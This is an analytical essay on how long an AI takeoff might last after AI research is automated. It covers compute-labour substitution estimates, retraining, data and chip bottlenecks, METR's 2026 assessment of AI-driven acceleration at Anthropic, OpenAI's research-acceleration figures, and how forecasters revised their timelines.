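Here *Y* is research output, *K* is computing power for experiments, *L* is labour, and α is the weight on computing power. The exponent ρ (rho) describes how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, they are fully interchangeable. If ρ is negative, output has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise. Economists often instead report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is above 1 when ρ is positive and below 1 when ρ is negative.

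Suppose α is 0.5, *K* stays at 1, and labour, *L*, rises from 1 to 1,000, roughly the increase from the thousands of people a leading company employs to the millions of AI researchers its chips could run. If ρ is −1, research output, *Y*, becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or about 2, so a thousand times the labour only doubles output.

We can turn this into a duration by using *Y* as the research effort in the equation for software progress, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5. We also assume that software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months before full automation, that superintelligence is ten doublings away, and that AI labour doubles whenever efficiency does.

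| ρ | Output from 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling on output | Ten doublings, chips fixed | Ten doublings, chips growing 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times | 18½ years | just under 4 years |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times | 4¾ years | 2 years 2 months |
| close to 0 | 32 times | none | 11 months | 9 months |

A small drop in ρ, from about 0 to −0.2, lengthens takeoff from months to years. The last column shows that ordinary growth in chip supply greatly eases a severe shortage, but takeoff still lasts years if ρ is clearly negative.

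The middle row also shows how much the third premise matters. With chips fixed, the first five doublings take only ten months and the next five take almost four years. If superintelligence were five doublings away instead of ten, the same shortage would hardly delay it.

A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues that a strongly negative ρ doesn't fit the history of AI. If AI companies had today's staff but their only computer was a man with an abacus, the formula would imply that modern chips would speed up their research only about fourfold, which the commenter considers absurd. Over the thirteen years since AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network, the computing power available for experiments varied by about eight orders of magnitude and research labour by three or four. If ρ had been −1 throughout, labour would have become the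 bottleneck long ago, and most of that computing power would have added almost nothing.

This is a good argument against a severe shortage of raw computing power. But experiments also use far more computing power than they used to, so the number of useful experiments a company can run may have risen much less than its total computing power.

### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. If wages rise relative to the cost of computing power, a company that can easily replace people with chips will buy many more chips per employee, while one that can't will keep the ratio about the same.

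Their baseline version uses raw computing power. Chips became much cheaper relative to staff over the period, and companies used far more computing power per employee. The resulting σ is 2.58, which means labour and chips can easily substitute for each other. With this value in the earlier example, a thousandfold rise in labour would multiply research output by about 330.

In the other version, research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Although chips got cheaper, the models grew so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company also runs more experiments.

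Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, software progress can explode without more chips only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers could have caused an explosion by themselves, which they consider fairly implausible. But they define an explosion as growth that keeps accelerating without limit, and superintelligence may need only a few doublings, so a σ slightly below 1 could rule out their explosion and still allow a takeoff of months.

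We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu trust the data in the baseline more, but they note a sign that the baseline leaves something out. If raw computing power were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the analysis shouldn't change σ, but it lowers σ from 2.58 to about zero. The baseline result is also sensitive to how the price of computing power is calculated. Whitfill and Wu say that labour and chips come out as substitutes in every variant of the baseline they tried, but when they calculated that price differently, σ fell to 0.89, just below 1, with a margin of error that includes 1. In the earlier example, with σ at 0.89, a thousandfold rise in labour would produce a 16-fold gain instead of a 330-fold one.

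The version based on large experiments has a worse problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no record of how many experiments the companies ran. They used a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of large experiments is therefore constant by assumption, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

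Even OpenAI's ratio of experiment compute to training compute in 2024 is disputed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, which would make the ratio nine instead of one third. An error in the ratio wouldn't distort σ if it were the same for every company and year, but there is little reason to think the error stayed the same for a decade at four companies.

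Whitfill and Wu's two estimates support opposite conclusions about whether a chip shortage would prolong takeoff. Their paper is still useful because it shows that researchers need to find out whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, a chip shortage could easily last years. The argument from chips is much weaker if small experiments remain informative.

### Training new models from scratch

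The time needed to go once around the feedback loop, which Ord calls the generation time, can't be shorter than the time needed for retraining. If training runs take three months, a takeoff that needs many generations would last years.

However, the gain from each generation can grow. If one new model doubles software efficiency and the next three multiply it by 4, 16 and 256, those four generations produce fifteen doublings in a year.

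Companies may also be able to shorten the loop. Chan and colleagues mention improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, and using more efficient algorithms to reach a given level of capability with less training. Forethought concluded that retraining would slow progress, but that plausible workarounds might still allow an explosion. Nobody has direct evidence of how much these methods can shorten the loop. A company that uses better algorithms to finish training sooner gives up some of the capability a full-length run would have produced.

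Retraining is a strong reason to doubt that takeoff will last only a few weeks, but a weaker reason to expect it to last several years. Retraining alone would stretch takeoff to three years only if takeoff required twelve consecutive three-month training runs. That would be plausible if each new model were only modestly better than the last, but not if the gains grew quickly.

Some steps in research may also have to happen in order. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises the standard assumption that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. This might be true when a company goes from a thousand researchers to two thousand, but it is hard to believe for a jump from ten million to twenty million, because there may not be enough separate pieces of work. Epoch AI still expects automated research to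 produce a technological explosion, so this argument is a reason to lengthen a forecast somewhat, but not to dismiss a fast takeoff.

### Weak links

The slowest essential steps in a project, which economists sometimes call weak links, limit how fast the whole project can go. Suppose AI makes 95% of research work a thousand times faster, and the other 5% takes as long as before. Research as a whole then speeds up about twentyfold, and speeding up the 95% even more would add almost nothing. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

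A research task that only people can do delays the start of takeoff but doesn't lengthen it. A research task lengthens takeoff only if AI can do it but no faster than a person could, for example because it involves waiting for a slow result. Outside AI research, a few tasks that are hard to automate could delay the end of takeoff.

The usual reply is that the slow parts of research shrink over time. If the slow part shrinks from 5% to 2.5%, the maximum speed-up rises from 20x to 40x, and another halving raises it to 80x. Tadepalli's model includes this process but leaves out shortages of chips for experiments and training, so its results aren't evidence against a compute bottleneck.

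*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the reply to the whole economy. In its model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in the model if automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues describe this as a result about automating both software and hardware research.

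The finding counters the view that a single hard task must stop an explosion, but it is weaker evidence for a takeoff of months. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Superintelligence would come before then, but a takeoff of two or three years would still fit the simulation. As Chan and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard or how much they would hold back the rest.

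### Data and feedback from the real world

AI models have learned mostly from text on the internet, and Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of such text will grow too slowly to support even today's pace of progress after 2028. For mathematics and coding, companies have found a substitute. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the model learns from its successes. Much of AI research suits this method too, but in biology, checking an answer may take an experiment lasting weeks.

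Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, makes the best case that data would stretch takeoff to years, in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. He argues that experts carry much of what they know in their heads, and that other knowledge depends on studies nobody has done yet. Even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, Reed thinks developers would need months of recordings to begin, their first attempt at training on them would fail, and learning how to use this kind of data would take more time. Such delays could add several years to takeoff.

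Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training exercises for AI developers, reports a similar problem. To teach models to resist attacks, his firm needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and the supply of good ones is limited. He warned Transformer that trying to go too fast would "just produce slop".

Davidson answers that people learn from far less data than AI does. A teenager can learn to drive with about twenty hours of practice, so much more efficient learning must be possible, and an AI that learned this way would need only a little data from each new field. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and Davidson expects them to find a way around the shortage.

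Davidson's example of the teenager shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that AI would discover how to do it within months. The teenager has also had sixteen years of practice at seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do. Reed thinks automated researchers would be worst at inventing new ways of learning. If he is right, AI is further from replacing the best human researchers than it looks, and takeoff would start later. His TSMC example is more relevant to how long takeoff lasts, because AI could still lack skills of that kind after taking over its own research.

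Experts disagree about how important data has been so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite one argument that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, and another that most of it comes from getting more out of the same data. A shortage of new data threatens software progress in general only if the first argument is right.

### Making more chips

A chip shortage would last only if AI can't expand the supply quickly, which is the fourth premise. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress by itself. The estimates are about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips.

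The feedback loops most likely to keep accelerating are also the slowest. An improved algorithm can go into use almost immediately, whereas Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements usually depend on years-long manufacturing and construction cycles. Ord describes an old, very optimistic model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI takes over the work of speeding up computers. Even there, the first doubling of speed takes two years. The next takes one year, the one after that six months, and the whole infinite series finishes after four years. Ord adds that there are practical limits to how quickly anyone can produce a new generation of chips.

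In the earlier example, a company's stock of chips would have to grow about a hundredfold in a year to allow ten doublings of software efficiency in that year if ρ is −0.2, and more than a thousandfold if ρ is −1. It currently grows 3.3-fold a year. AI could probably shorten a shortage from decades to a few years, but for takeoff to last only months, software progress would have to depend largely on chips that companies already had.

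A company can also move chips from one use to another, which is much quicker than making new ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. But chips that run AI researchers aren't available for those researchers' experiments. A company can also make such a shift only once, since the share can't go above 100%.

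### Seeing a limit before it binds

To show that a shortage of chips would stretch takeoff to years, a company would need to find that teams with a hundred times as much AI labour, but the same chips, make only two or three times as much progress. It would also need to find that improvements discovered on small models regularly fail on large ones, since otherwise the teams could learn to run smaller experiments. Evidence that training time would stretch takeoff would be that nearly all gains in capability require a full retraining, and that each retraining adds only about as much as the one before. Evidence for a lasting data shortage would be that AI still needs large amounts of new human data to master each new field, even after researchers have found better ways for it to learn.

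METR reported no significant bottleneck when it investigated Anthropic, but that is only weak evidence about what would happen later. With chips fixed, doubling today's labour would raise research output by 33% if ρ is −1, 40% if it is −0.2, 41% if it is close to 0, and 47% with the high σ from Whitfill and Wu's baseline. A company could hardly tell these cases apart in ordinary work, but a thousandfold increase in labour would multiply output by 2 if ρ is −1 and by 330 with the high σ.

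Suppose a forecaster thinks takeoff is equally likely to last months or years. She puts the chance that investigators would find no bottleneck today at 95% if takeoff will last months and 80% if it will last years. The second figure is high because she expects most limits to start slowing progress only after AI has taken over the research. If investigators find no bottleneck, her probability of "months" should rise from 50% to 54%.

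The ease of replacing chips with labour, σ, may also change as research grows. In a forum discussion of the paper, Whitfill wrote that if σ falls over time, progress might explode for a while and then fizzle out once σ drops below 1. A company could therefore go through several fast doublings, with no sign of a chip shortage, before the limit slowed its progress.

The evidence gets much stronger once AI labour has grown a hundredfold without matching growth in chips. Research output would then have doubled if ρ is −1, risen sixfold if it is −0.2, and risen tenfold if it is close to 0. Companies could measure the difference. But by then AI would probably be doing most of the research, and a takeoff of months might already have begun.

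## Measured acceleration inside AI companies

People can measure how much AI speeds up human-led research long before a company automates all its research. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. OpenAI reported the same month that its models were improving only about a sixth faster than the industry's recent trend.

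If research is already fast when AI takes over the last human tasks, the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation will come sooner. A speed-up that keeps growing as models improve would also suggest a strong feedback loop, much more than a single gain that levelled off would.

### METR at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the results a week later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

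METR's investigators saw far more than any outsider had before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reproduces METR's list, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency, training compute in each area, headcount, staff surveys, code volume and spending on AI agents. The investigators also interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

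METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

Most METR staff on the project, drawing on more than this index, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Their judgement covers only tasks that someone can state precisely and grade. METR is less sure how far the gains extend to open-ended work.

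### The range around 1.9

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval accounts for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models. It also doesn't account for METR's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Other assumptions give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

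An index needs this kind of assumption to set how many points a newly solved hard task is worth. The assumption matters more as models approach full marks on the older tests, because only the hardest tasks then distinguish one model from the next. This is increasingly true of Anthropic's benchmarks. The true figure could therefore be below 1.5, and at 1.1 there would be almost no acceleration to explain.

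When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 could be too low for Anthropic.

The result also depends on a few unreleased models. Anthropic reported an estimate of about 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. Three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR placed unreleased models on the chart by the date most employees could use them.

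thezvi points out that, without the internal models, one could argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, when it introduced its Mythos models in the spring of 2026, and otherwise rose at the old rate. The new trend is about 29 points a year, up from about 15. A single jump of 14 points plus a year at the old rate would also have added 29 points, but the following year would add only 15. Such a jump would be little evidence of a feedback loop.

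METR thought its newest data made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump, but both may have happened. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) re-plotted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep, also matched the points quite well. The exercise is informal and uses few data points, but it's a reasonable reading of the chart, and it leaves a smaller continuing acceleration than 1.9.

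### AI's share of the speed-up

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. An overall pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old rate, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times the old rate. The result depends more on the overall pace than on the share:

| Overall pace | If AI accounts for 50% | If AI accounts for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 | 1.24 |
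| 1.4 times | 1.2 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 times | 2 | 2.6 |

The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's part has grown since. So far AI has mostly assisted researchers. One employee told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and they now try far more ideas. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

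Among the other possible causes, METR most firmly ruled out faster growth in training compute. It had Anthropic's compute figures and says it is confident that they don't explain the acceleration. But compute kept growing, and presumably kept adding to progress at about its old rate. If compute and better software each accounted for half of the old progress, software progress must have sped up 2.8-fold for total progress to speed up 1.9-fold (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.9).

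This has a large effect on forecasts of duration. If Anthropic's software efficiency doubled every 4.5 months before October 2025, as Chan and colleagues estimated, it would now double every 1.6 months. If the first doubling after full automation also took 1.6 months, *r* would have to be above about 1.2 for ten doublings to fit into a year (with λ at 0.6, as before). With METR's lower figure of 1.4 for the overall pace, the first doubling would take 2.5 months and *r* would have to be above about 1.9. The dispute over how to measure Anthropic's progress therefore matters about as much as the dispute over *r*.

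A 2.8-fold rise in the pace of software progress is also suspiciously large. With λ at 0.6, it would take more than five times the research effort, so either AI has added a great deal of effort or part of the measured acceleration isn't real. Before it saw the data, METR had the same worry. In uncutnews.ch's German translation of its assessment, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR explains that a clear acceleration would be surprising because, given diminishing returns and the dependence on compute, other inputs would have to grow remarkably.

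Hiring is harder to rule out than compute as a cause of the speed-up. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. But Anthropic was also hiring before October 2025, so new staff explain an acceleration only if headcount grew faster than its earlier trend. If half of the old progress came from compute and λ is 0.6, explaining the whole 1.9-fold speed-up would take more than five times as many researchers as that trend would have produced. Explaining only the part that METR doesn't attribute to AI would take about two-thirds more researchers than the trend, which is far more plausible. METR saw the headcount, but outsiders can't check whether it grew that much.

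New training methods are another possible cause. Epoch AI found that AI progress in general has sped up since 2023 and that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, seem to be the reason. Their scores have improved two to three times as fast as those of other models. But developers were already releasing reasoning models before October 2025, so the method alone doesn't explain why Anthropic's pace rose then.

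METR could not rule out two other problems, either of which would make the true acceleration smaller than the measured one. First, Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If its scores rose a quarter more slowly than normal in that period, its recent progress would be only 1.4 times the normal rate. Second, AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, which are also the easiest to train a model on. AI's 80% share would apply only to the acceleration left after correcting for these problems.

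The estimate could also be too low. METR mentions evidence that some growth rates have recently risen further, and that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world. Anthropic has probably sped up, with AI a large part of the reason, but a 1.3x speed-up from AI would fit the published evidence almost as well as a 1.7x speed-up.

### OpenAI's smaller increase

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, tracks the inputs, process and outputs of AI research. The inputs are spending on AI agents and researchers' time, the process is what researchers do and how they see it, and the outputs are lines of code, experiments and a capability score. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), that score, an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), has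 risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the industry's leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024.

OpenAI's 16.4 points a year is about 1.17 times the industry trend, but this ratio isn't comparable with METR's 1.9. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, whereas the industry trend covers an overlapping period and includes OpenAI's models. OpenAI's acceleration relative to its own past would be 1.6 if its score had previously risen by 10 points a year, but only 1.17 if it had risen by 14. The two companies' points aren't interchangeable either, because each company chooses its own benchmarks, so Anthropic's 29 points a year doesn't mean that it is improving almost twice as fast as OpenAI.

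Both companies' figures could be right. Anthropic may have been behind on these benchmarks and caught up, partly by using methods other companies had already found. A company that is catching up can accelerate without any change in the pace of the leading models, and METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is consistent with this. Still, a forecaster who expected AI to be doubling the pace of research everywhere should shift somewhat toward a weaker feedback loop after seeing OpenAI's number.

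OpenAI's activity rose much faster than its capability score. The daily work done by AI agents rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher. By October, the median researcher's daily agent use would have cost about $2,400 at OpenAI's list prices. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

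OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. For example, agents might succeed at 70% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If researchers learnt to delegate better, raising the share of easy tasks from 10% to 50%, the overall success rate would rise from 25% to 45% even if the agents hadn't improved. Such a shift probably doesn't explain all of the reported improvement, but nobody can tell from the published rates how much it explains.

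The agents also do much better at some tasks than others, succeeding 79% of the time when they monitor a training run but only 25% of the time when they write code for the systems that serve models to users. Researchers still credited people with most of the central ideas behind OpenAI's latest models, though some who worked on pre-training had developed ideas together with Codex, the company's coding agent. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that more activity doesn't by itself establish faster scientific progress. In an earlier study on 6 September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity because research has many potential bottlenecks.

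### Code, surveys and polls

Companies also publish evidence that doesn't measure their models' progress. Records of researchers' work deserve more weight than their impressions, and questions that make people choose between resources deserve more weight than questions about how much faster they feel.

To compare these figures with METR's, we need to convert researchers' output into a whole company's pace of progress. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, cites Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that this pace is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling every researcher's output with the same compute would make progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponents are guesses, so the conversions are rough.

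Code volume is the best of the weaker evidence. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared software as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, then under a standard economic formula, research output is proportional to the square root of the code times the square root of everything else. A researcher with eight times the code and no other help would then produce about 2.8 times as much research.

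Kwa shows that this result hardly depends on how well extra code can replace other research work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers will have shifted time from coding to other work, so they could write eight times as much code only if AI had made coding at least 23 times faster. If code is a good replacement, researchers now spend nearly all their time on it, and AI need only have made them about four times faster at coding. Total output rises to between 2.7 and 3.1 times its old level in both cases.

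Counting lines of code has faults that no formula corrects. One is that AI may use more lines for the same purpose. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code for a task when they could use AI, though that estimate was very imprecise. Correcting for this, and for AI helping most with easier code, reduces Kwa's result to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers also write programs they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as one that diagrams everything a project depends on, and they may write more code just because it has become fun. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and stresses that some of his colleagues disagree. By Greenblatt's rule, 2.5 corresponds to an overall speed-up of about 1.7.

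Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the index doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If leading a task meant doing all of it, a 26% share would mean 1.4 to 2.5 times as much research labour under Davidson's formula for partial automation. People still spend time supervising that work, so the real gain is probably smaller.

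OpenAI asked 101 research employees what they would give up for three months to keep their AI coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. By Greenblatt's rule, losing 40% of the labour would slow progress by about a quarter, so agents that offset this loss must speed it up by a factor of about 1.3. The answer about computing power implies a factor of about 1.2. These choices are hypothetical, but they probably make people think harder than asking them to estimate the speedup directly.

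Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, and their speed by 3. The increase in speed overstates the increase in value if people use AI for tasks that were not worth doing without it. The workers also estimated that the increase in value was 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times a year later.

People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attempt to repeat the trial with much better tools failed because many developers refused to work without AI. The researchers had also cut the pay from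 $150 to $50 an hour, and they couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. They think the refusals made AI look less useful than it is.

The most dramatic estimate comes from the weakest evidence, informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's employees voted with emoji. On average, they said the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If that were true of all research labour, Anthropic would be progressing almost four times as fast as it would without AI, which exceeds even the threefold speedup that METR would not have found surprising. METR gave the polls very little weight. The change over time may be more informative than the level. A few months earlier, employees had given about half that figure for Claude Mythos 5, so if they exaggerated by the same factor both times, AI has become about twice as useful to them.

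| Evidence | Reported or estimated figure | Approximate speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Code volume, as Kwa interprets it | 2.5 times the output per researcher | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's index | Claude leads 26% of research | at most 1.2–1.6 |
| OpenAI employees' choices | 40% of the team or 30% of its compute | 1.2–1.3 |
| METR's survey | 1.4–2 times the value of work | 1.2–1.5 |
| Anthropic's Slack polls | 12 times the productivity | 3.9 |

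Apart from the polls, these figures fall between 1.2 and 1.7. This range mostly overlaps with the lower half of the one that METR's assessment implies for AI's contribution. The agreement isn't strong confirmation, because the figures come from different companies and months, and all the conversions share the same guess about labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues used engineers' reported speed-ups to estimate that each ECI point adds 9% to research productivity, so the faults of self-reports weaken that estimate too.

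### Anthropic's own risk reports

Companies' own accounts of acceleration deserve checking even when their conclusions are right. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but only because of evidence that appeared later. It judged that Anthropic's own evidence could not establish the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few people, coarse answer options and poor framing, and had counted a missing answer as a "no".

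METR's more important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the risk from AI that greatly speeds up research before automating it completely. Anthropic's argument also relied on evidence that wasn't public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration as part of that evidence.

By August, Anthropic was saying publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Readers could easily have taken that to mean a factor of 1.3. According to Brinsa, the private version of the August report had a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that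 "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the assessment in November, accepts that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already. The October figures are similarly inconclusive. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, it has doubled the pace by itself only if the overall pace is at least 2.25 times the old one, which is above METR's main estimate of 1.9 but well within its confidence interval.

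### What Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information. According to METR, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on missing evidence. The material it could not describe included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

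Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, gave more detail in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. This is a serious reason, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research could shorten the time available to make AI safe.

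METR says the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine them, so seeing it would not have settled everything. METR changed its view of possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detail, and it isn't confident in its finding that none is likely to stop progress in the next twelve months.

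METR also disclosed facts that bear on its independence. It is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety work.

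Anthropic had an interest in the result. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving quickly. But METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and investigators who change their minds after seeing private data deserve more trust than those who find what they expected. METR's judgement should therefore count as significant evidence, though weaker than data that several groups could analyse independently.

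The withheld evidence is also what forecasters of takeoff duration need most. A forecaster could use estimates of algorithmic progress, along with headcount and experiment compute, to calculate *r* and to look for signs that a shortage of chips is slowing research. The published index mainly shows how fast the models are improving now. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, and people who expect a short takeoff have as much reason to object.

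McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of its speed of progress "in the coming weeks". Yearly growth rates for its software efficiency, research staff and experiment compute would let outsiders make their own estimate of *r* for the company where METR found the acceleration, whereas a second headline figure near 2 would add little. Anthropic could publish those rates without describing its techniques.

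## Why the same evidence moved some forecasters and not others

METR's report on Anthropic led several forecasters to expect superintelligence years sooner, while others who read it barely changed their minds. They differ over how far a measurement taken while people still run AI research can support a forecast of what happens once they don't. The argument for a takeoff of months goes like this:

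1. AI progress has sped up.
2. AI's help with research is the main cause.
3. That help will keep growing as the models improve.
4. No shortage of chips, data or ideas will stop the acceleration before superintelligence.
5. Therefore takeoff will last months.

Investigators with enough access can check premises 1 and 2, which are claims about the present. Premises 3 and 4 are extrapolations that nobody can check until AI has taken over much more of the work. The conclusion also depends on how far superintelligence is from full automation, which the argument doesn't estimate. A reader can therefore accept everything METR found and still expect takeoff to last years.

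### The forecasters who moved

Lifland moved his median date for SAR from about 2030 to 2027, according to his post reprinted by thezvi. Kokotajlo also expects SAR in 2027, though in August he gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest reason. They infer from it that AI alone has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times the old rate, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

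They then estimated the date of SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in workers' own estimates of how much AI multiplies their labour | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up that each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
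| Davidson's toy model | some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

These dates are less certain than their closeness suggests, because several of the methods rely on Anthropic's measurements of itself. If Anthropic overestimates progress in its index or AI's role in its ratings, several dates would move later together.

The first four methods extend a trend only until it reaches SAR, so they can't help forecast what comes afterwards. Davidson's toy model goes further and gives superintelligence in about a year. But that result assumes that better software alone can sustain an explosion, which is most of what sceptics of short takeoffs deny.

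The AI Futures Model also simulates what happens after SAR. Lifland and colleagues kept its equations and input ranges but discarded every simulation that didn't match METR's estimate. In Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4% of simulations had reached 1.7 by November, so the new forecast depends on simulations with unusual inputs. If Anthropic sped up for a reason the model leaves out, those simulations match the estimate by luck and are a poor guide to what happens after SAR. The forecasters looked for the model's mistake, but they call that analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions.

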